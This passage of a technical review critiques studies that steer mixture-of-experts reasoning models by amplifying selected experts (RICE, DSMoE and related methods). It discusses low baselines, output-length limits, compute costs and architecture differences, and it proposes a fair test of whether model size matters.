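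4. Rank the experts for a token that has nothing to do with thinking but also appears once per problem, such as the marker that ends the user's question. If its experts recur just as often, recurrence at the opening tag says little about thinking.

Adding problems would make the test much stronger, but sampling more answers to the same problems would add little. Only the question precedes the opening tag, so the router selects the same experts there for every answer, apart from rounding differences. Sixteen answers to one problem therefore provide 16 different closing tags but only one independent observation of the opening tag. Earlier years of AIME could supply more mathematics problems, and Wang, Fayyaz and Peng have already used 330 GPQA questions from outside the Diamond set.

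The last step is to steer the model with several of the resulting pairs and compare its sampled answers on problems not used to select them. If different pairs work equally well, the variation between lists does no harm. If the same pair is selected repeatedly but accuracy does not improve, something other than unstable selection is limiting RICE. Because this step does require new runs, Qwen3-30B-A3B would be more practical to start with than DeepSeek-R1, and its reasoning-step experts are already available for comparison.

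## Applying the method to smaller models

Wang and colleagues tested RICE on only two models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and Qwen3-235B with 235 billion. They say this was because few open mixture-of-experts models for long reasoning were available at the time. Do and colleagues see the narrow testing as a weakness, calling the approach "currently limited to extremely large reasoning models".

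Availability only partly explains the focus on large models. In *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507*, the software developer Simon Willison dates the release of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model from the same family, to late April 2025, and the RICE paper appeared in May. The team may not have had time to add the smaller model at first, but Wang and colleagues still name only the two large models in the abstract of the conference version.

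The objection matters in practice because few people can run a model as large as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and needed 16 processors. Do and colleagues ran models of 20 and 30 billion parameters on two. But the objection depends on large models benefiting from RICE. The large models' gains almost disappeared when answers were sampled, so a failure on small models would not by itself show that size is the problem.

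### RICE on four smaller models

Do and colleagues ran RICE and DSMoE on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and on two later versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thinking variant that writes out its reasoning before answering and an instruct variant without this step. The table shows average accuracy over four subjects of MMLU-Pro (mathematics, biology, physics and chemistry) and the three sciences of GPQA Diamond.

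| | MMLU-Pro, unedited | RICE | DSMoE | GPQA, unedited | RICE | DSMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 63.4% | 61.0% | 67.1% | 52.5% | 53.6% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 81.7% | 82.4% | 83.3% | 64.4% | 54.5% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% | 66.9% | 69.6% | 51.9% | 36.4% | 56.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.8% | 82.1% | 84.4% | 65.6% | 64.1% | 72.4% |

The GPQA averages again weight the three sciences equally despite their different sizes. Converting the percentages back into questions gives a more consistent picture:

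| Correct out of 198 | Unedited | RICE | DSMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 107 | 102 | 154 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 124 | 112 | 134 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 102 | 67 | 111 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 134 | 126 | 145 |

All four models answered fewer questions correctly with RICE, including gpt-oss-20b, whose published average rose. Chance could explain much of the smaller losses, but not the thinking variant's loss of 35 questions. In chemistry, that model fell from 44 correct answers out of 93 to 19, or 20.4%, which is no better than guessing among four options.

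Do and colleagues tested two of the models on AIME:

| | Unedited | RICE | DSMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 46.7% | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 56.7% | 77.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b, AIME 2025 | 66.3% | 46.7% | 78.6% |

With RICE, each model solved two more problems on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, one model's score did not change and the other model solved about six fewer problems. Three of the figures for gpt-oss-20b (77.3%, 66.3% and 78.6%) do not correspond to a whole number of problems out of 30. They may be averages over several runs, but Do and colleagues do not give the number of runs.

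### No clean size threshold

On MMLU-Pro, RICE seems to work better on larger models. It lowered the 20-billion-parameter model's score by 2.4 points, raised the scores of the two 30-billion-parameter models by less than one point, and raised the largest model's score by 12.3 points. This pattern does not hold on GPQA, where the largest model lost eight correct answers and the smallest lost five. The two Qwen variants have the same number of parameters, layers and experts, yet one lost 12 correct answers and the other 35, so something other than size must explain that difference.

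Total parameters are also a crude measure of size in these models. gpt-oss-20b uses 3.6 billion parameters per token and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 3 billion, so the model with fewer total parameters does more computation per token. gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion, compared with 22 billion in Qwen3-235B and 37 billion in DeepSeek-R1. By this measure, all four models are small and similar, and neither team tested anything between 5.1 and 22 billion. Ranking the models by number of experts changes the order again, since gpt-oss-120b has 4,608 selectable experts and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144.

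### Whether the smaller models received the same method

RICE ranks experts by their use at the opening thinking tag, which Qwen3-30B-Instruct does not produce. Qwen states in its model card that this variant supports only non-thinking mode. The score divides by the number of opening tags, which is zero here, so it is undefined. Do and colleagues still report RICE results for this model without explaining which tokens they used instead.

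According to Qwen, the thinking variant's output normally contains only the closing tag, because the template that formats the user's question already supplies the opening one. Routing records that cover only the generated text would contain no opening tags. RICE subtracts the score for the closing tag, so without the opening tag it would favour experts that the model avoids at the end of its thinking. Recording routing for the template as well solves this. Both prompts that Wang and colleagues print for DeepSeek-R1 already contain the opening tag, so their records presumably included it.

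The gpt-oss models separate reasoning from the answer with channel names instead of these tags, so RICE would need different markers for them too. The choice of markers could affect which experts rank highest.

Do and colleagues argue that RICE does not generalise to standard models because it depends on thinking tokens. The instruct variant's loss on GPQA fits this explanation. But RICE slightly raised that variant's MMLU-Pro score, and the largest GPQA loss was in the thinking variant, which does write out its reasoning.

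Their description of the edit is also puzzling. They write that RICE steers the router "on a per-sample basis", which would mean the edit could not be prepared in advance, but the published method uses the same experts and multiplier for every problem. Perhaps they mean only that the multiplication happens while the model runs. If they selected new experts for each question, though, each ranking would be based on a single opening tag.

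However, Do and colleagues built their method on RICE's public code, so they may well have run the original procedure where the tags allowed it. Knowing which experts and multipliers they used for RICE would settle this, but they report neither.

### Baselines below the official scores

The scores of the unedited models raise a further doubt. Thinking should help on hard questions, yet in these experiments the thinking variant scored 15.6 points below the instruct variant on MMLU-Pro and 12.5 points below it on GPQA. Qwen's own results show the reverse:

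| | MMLU-Pro, Qwen | MMLU-Pro, Do and colleagues | GPQA, Qwen | GPQA, Do and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 78.4% | 81.7% | 70.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 80.9% | 66.1% | 73.4% | 51.9% |

The MMLU-Pro columns are not strictly comparable, because Do and colleagues average four subjects while Qwen covers the whole test. This difference may explain why the instruct variant scored slightly above its official result, but it is unlikely to explain why the thinking variant scored almost 15 points below its own. Thinking also scored higher in Qwen's official results for the original Qwen3-30B-A3B, which reached 65.8% on GPQA with thinking and 54.8% without.

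One possible cause is a limit on output length, which can cut a thinking model off before it answers. Qwen allowed the thinking variant 32,768 output tokens on most tests and 81,920 on the hardest. Do and colleagues don't report the limit they used.

Suppose the thinking variant answers 73.4% of GPQA questions correctly when it finishes, and every unfinished answer counts as wrong. If it finished about 70% of its answers, it would score 51.5%, which is its actual result to the nearest whole question. RICE's 33.8% would correspond to finishing 46%. These figures are only illustrative, since models are more likely to run out of tokens on hard questions. Still, an edit could change the score considerably by changing the length of the reasoning but not its quality. Greedy decoding might have a similar effect, because Qwen warns that it can make thinking models get stuck repeating themselves.

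Ordinary fine-tuning also lowered scores sharply in this set-up. Do and colleagues fine-tuned the thinking variant by training added parameters equal to about 2.7% of the model, and its GPQA average fell from 51.9% to 34.2%, slightly worse than with RICE. Two very different changes had almost the same result, which suggests that something in the set-up made this model fragile.

Unedited, gpt-oss-120b scored 82.4% in MMLU-Pro physics but only 50.2% in chemistry. RICE raised the chemistry score to 78.0%, fine-tuning to 79.8% and DSMoE to 79.2%, while the physics score barely changed. Such similar gains from three different methods more likely came from fixing many answers that were unfinished or in a format the grading program could not read than from adding the same missing chemistry knowledge. RICE's 12.3-point average gain on this model therefore depends heavily on the low chemistry baseline.

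A second paper from the same group also has a low baseline. In *Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers*, Do, Le and Tran (2026) gave gpt-oss-20b ten worked examples and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where it solved 36.8%. In the DSMoE experiments, the same model solved half of the far harder AIME 2024 problems. Deleting a random quarter of its experts raised its score on a yes-or-no reading test from 62.8% to 66.5%. The two papers use different test procedures, so these results do not explain what went wrong in the DSMoE experiments, but they do show how much a test procedure can lower a capable model's score.

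Publishing the length of each answer and the share of unfinished ones would show whether cut-off reasoning is the cause. Until then, the results on smaller models are weak evidence for or against RICE.

### DSMoE's gains and the one-expert test

DSMoE beat the unedited model in all 32 comparisons that Do and colleagues report (16 on MMLU-Pro, 12 on GPQA and four on AIME). It beat RICE in 31 of them and tied in the other. DSMoE improved on the unedited model much more consistently than RICE did, and some of its gains are far too large to be due to chance. With its chemistry experts amplified, gpt-oss-20b answered 69 of the 93 GPQA chemistry questions correctly, up from 44.

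But these results also depend on the baselines. On GPQA, the instruct variant averaged 69.5% with DSMoE and the thinking variant 56.7%, both below the scores that Qwen reports for the unedited models (70.4% and 73.4%). DSMoE may therefore have recovered accuracy that these models had lost because of the test set-up. Oddly, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model answered 27 fewer GPQA questions correctly than the 120-billion-parameter one without DSMoE, but nine more with it.

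Do and colleagues print excerpts from one AIME 2024 problem. The task is to find xy, where x and y are both greater than 1 and logₓ(yˣ) = log_y(x⁴ʸ) = 10. Moving the exponents to the front gives x · logₓ(y) = 10 and 4y · log_y(x) = 10. The two logarithms multiply to 1, so multiplying the equations gives 4xy = 100, and xy = 25.

The unedited gpt-oss-20b tried more than 20 numerical values, decided no solution existed and answered 0. With DSMoE, the model assumed xy was 25 and solved for the numbers approximately. It accepted 25 because the two sides of an equation then came to 27.904 and 27.913. The answer is right, but the excerpt contains no derivation of it, much as in RICE's hexagon example.

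In a separate test of whether subject experts exist at all sizes, Do and colleagues tripled the router weight of the highest-ranked mathematics expert in each of ten models, from Phi-tiny-MoE with 3.8 billion parameters to gpt-oss-120b. On a tenth of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, all ten models improved, by 3% to 45%. The researchers conclude that each model has at least one expert specific to mathematics.

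Tripling this expert's weight probably helped in this set-up, since ten improvements out of ten would have a probability of about 0.001 if the edit were as likely to hurt as to help. The conclusion about mathematics needs more evidence, because there was no comparison with a random expert or with one that ranked highest for another subject. The sample also had only around a hundred questions, so a gain of 3% is only a few answers.

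The larger gains may come from better formatting rather than better mathematics. Three of the ten models, OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE, are base models without the usual training to follow instructions. Such models often fail to give an answer in the requested form, and a small disturbance can change how often they fail. Counting the answers that the grading program could read, with and without the edit, would show which of the two the expert improved.

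Do and colleagues tested DSMoE on models no larger than gpt-oss-120b and leave models above 400 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-R1, to future work. Their objection to RICE therefore applies to DSMoE in reverse.

### The dispute over cost

Both teams say their method needs little compute. Wang and colleagues write that finding thinking experts takes "only a single forward propagation", or one pass of text through the model. Do and colleagues count one pass per thinking token for RICE and one per question for DSMoE, and conclude that RICE needs orders of magnitude more compute.

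The two counts differ in whether they assume the model's answers already exist. If they do, one pass over each answer is enough to record the routing at every token; otherwise, the model must first generate the answers, which takes one pass per token. Anyone who has just tested a model on AIME already has the answers and needs only to save the routing.

Comparing tokens is also fairer than comparing passes, because a pass over a question processes all its tokens together, while a generation pass processes one. RICE's record for DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2024 covers about 277,000 tokens. MMLU-Pro averages about 860 questions per subject, so if each is 100 tokens long, DSMoE processes 86,000 tokens per subject. Computing the gradients it needs takes roughly twice as much work as the forward pass, which brings the total to the equivalent of a forward pass over about 258,000 tokens, close to RICE's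 figure.

This estimate depends on the assumed question length, and generation is slower in practice because the model has to produce an answer's tokens one after another. DSMoE is probably faster for someone starting from nothing, but it needs more memory, which could rule it out for the largest models.

Do and colleagues also argue that DSMoE, unlike RICE, adds no computation while the model runs, because they can store the edited router weights in advance. RICE multiplies a gate weight whenever the model selects one of its two experts. That is at most two multiplications per token in a model that performs billions, so the difference is not a reason to prefer either method.

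### Size and architecture

The models in these experiments differ in much more than size. The table lists the features that affect RICE's edit. The last column shows what the selected experts' gate weights add up to after a multiplier of 64 without renormalisation, assuming the weights start out equal.

| | Layers with experts | Experts selected per layer | An average expert runs on | Total weight after the edit |
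|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58 | 8 of 256 | 1 token in 32 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94 | 8 of 128 | 1 token in 16 | 8.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 4 of 128 | 1 token in 32 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 8 of 128 | 1 token in 16 | 8.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 4 of 32 | 1 token in 8 | 16.8 |

Using RICE's DeepSeek-R1 settings unchanged on gpt-oss-20b would make the edit almost twice as strong and, for an average expert, four times as frequent. It would also affect two of 24 layers instead of two of 58. If accuracy fell, the multiplier could be too high for gpt-oss-20b's design, and a lower one might do no harm.

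Athmaram and colleagues compare architectures most directly, though they measured word probabilities rather than reasoning. They repeated their religion experiment on three more models. In each model, they built paths for six concepts and counted how many concepts had a distinct path. They then compared the probability of religion words on the religion path and on a random path.

| | Experts selected per layer | Concepts with their own path | Religion words, relative to a random path |
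|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6 of 6 | 7.1 times |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 3 of 6 | 3.2 times |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 6 of 6 | 1.3 times |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 5 of 6 | 0.2 times |

The largest model responded most to steering, but among the other three, larger models did not consistently respond more. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with about 16 billion parameters, is slightly larger than Qwen1.5-MoE and more than twice the size of OLMoE, yet steering it towards religion did not work at all.

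Athmaram and colleagues suggest that steering depends on whether a concept has its own path, which they link to the number of experts selected per token. The table does not support this well. Steering had little effect on OLMoE, where every concept has a separate path, and more than twice as much effect on Qwen1.5-MoE, where several concepts share a path.

The researchers propose that DeepSeek-V2-Lite has no single selectable expert responsible for a concept because its shared experts run for every token. But Qwen1.5-MoE has shared experts too. With only four models, which also differ in training data and expert design, almost any explanation could fit the results. The researchers describe the link as a correlation.

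Training can matter as much as architecture. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, so that each token's subject area was unusually clear. They measured specialisation by finding the largest share of each expert's tokens that came from one language, then averaging those shares over the experts. An expert's score could range from 1/8, if its tokens came equally from all eight languages, to 1, if they all came from one.

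The experiments compared 98 configurations that varied how training kept the experts equally used. The amount of text over which use had to balance mattered most. Specialisation conflicted directly with even use when each text had to use all experts evenly, but experts could specialise and still be evenly used when the balance applied across many texts at once. The balancing technique made little difference. Most of the models had 270 million parameters, but the result also held in one with 9.6 billion.

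These results show that one training choice can make two models of the same size differ greatly in specialisation, so a failure of RICE on one small model is weak evidence about small models in general. The results do not show that small models have thinking experts, because languages are much easier to separate than kinds of thinking.

### Why the total weight must stay fixed

Differences in how models scale gate weights also complicate comparisons between architectures. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the gate weights of the selected experts always add up to one, so promoting one expert takes weight from the others. OLMoE does not rescale its weights, and the edit by Athmaram and colleagues raised their total from about 0.4 to 0.98.

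The edit therefore changed only which expert dominated in Qwen, but in OLMoE it also made the experts' combined contribution about 2.5 times as large relative to the hidden state passing through the layer. Later layers had never received such large contributions in training, so a failure in OLMoE could come from the wrong expert or from too much total weight.

To separate the two, Athmaram and colleagues multiplied all the selected weights by about 0.4 / 0.98 = 0.41, which restored the normal total and left the chosen expert dominant. This correction made the format experiment work in OLMoE.

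Restoring the normal total did not make the religion experiment work. The average probability of a religion word was then 0.30% on the religion path and 0.23% on a random path, which gives the ratio of 1.3, but it was 0.32% in the unsteered model. The religion path looks effective only because the random path lowered the probability more. A comparison across models should therefore include the unsteered model as well as a random edit.

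RICE's usual version has the same problem, but worse, because it multiplies one weight and leaves the others unchanged. The difference between total weights of 8.9 and 16.8 in the earlier table comes entirely from the number of experts selected per layer. Any test of RICE on models with different designs should hold the total weight fixed, or at least tune the multiplier separately for each model.

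### Reasoning-step steering from 26 to 120 billion parameters

Steering reasoning-step experts worked on every smaller model that Wang, Fayyaz and Peng tried. The savings in tokens, averaged over the four tests, show no trend with size:

| | Total parameters | Active parameters | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 26 billion | 4 billion | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 23.7% |
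| Qwen3.6-35B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 42.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 5.1 billion | 39.5% |

The two Qwen models are almost the same size, but their savings differ by 18 points, far more than those of Qwen3.6-35B and gpt-oss-120b. The researchers chose which experts to steer, and how many, separately for each model, so differences in design did less harm than they would have with fixed settings.

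This is good evidence that models of this size have experts worth steering for shorter answers. It doesn't show that RICE works at this size, because RICE amplifies experts to improve accuracy. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng lacked the computing budget to test models above 120 billion parameters, and they say it is uncertain whether their method works as well on them. Larger models often have more experts per layer, so finding a good set would take longer.

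### Small models without experts

Many small reasoning models, including those that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, have one feed-forward network per layer and no router. They have no experts to select, so steering has to act on something else. Two methods from 2025 show the main options.

*SEAL*, which shortens reasoning, uses a steering vector. Its developers averaged the hidden states for thoughts that carry out a step and for those that reflect or change approach, then subtracted the second average from the first. The result, v, is a direction that leads from hesitation towards execution. While the model runs, the method adds a multiple of it to the hidden state:

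h′ = h + αv

If two entries of h are 2 and 3, the matching entries of v are 1 and −1, and α is 0.5, adding αv to h changes both entries to 2.5. α works like RICE's multiplier, and setting it too high also damages the text. Unlike an expert edit, the vector takes effect whether or not the model would have used a particular component.

*ThinkEdit*, by Sun, Yan and Weng, addresses the opposite problem, reasoning that is too short. The researchers looked for attention heads (the components that bring in information from earlier tokens) whose output pushes the hidden state towards short reasoning. They then edited the weights of a small share of the heads to remove that part of their output. The edit adds no computation when the model runs, but undoing it requires a copy of the original weights.

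Both methods choose their target by comparing groups of the model's own answers, as the expert methods do. Neither can show whether small models have thinking experts, because both were designed for models that don't necessarily have any.

### A fair test of size

The best available pair for testing the effect of model size is the original Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-235B. Both belong to the same family and can write thinking tags. Each has 128 experts per layer, selects eight for each token and has no shared experts. They differ in the number and size of their layers.

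1. Choose the experts in both models by the same rule, from answers to the same problems, and keep those problems out of the final test.
2. Tune the number of experts and the multiplier for each model on a separate set of problems, with the same number of attempts. Run the final test with and without renormalisation.
3. Apply the same edit to several random sets of experts that run equally often.
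4. Sample the answers with Qwen's recommended settings and an output limit of at least 32,768 tokens, and report how many answers remain unfinished.
5. Check that each unedited model comes close to its official score before steering it.

The test has to compare two models' gains, which takes more data than measuring one gain. With 16 answers to each of 60 problems, as in RICE's sampled test, the difference between the gains would have a standard error of up to about 2.7 points. RICE would have to raise one model's score by over five points more than the other's for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. Using 240 problems, or eight years of AIME, would halve the standard error.

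If only the larger model improved, that would be the first solid support for the scale objection. If neither improved, something other than size would be limiting RICE. The two gpt-oss models could be a second pair, but they would make the effect of size harder to isolate, because one has 32 experts per layer and the other 128, and both would need a substitute for the thinking tags.
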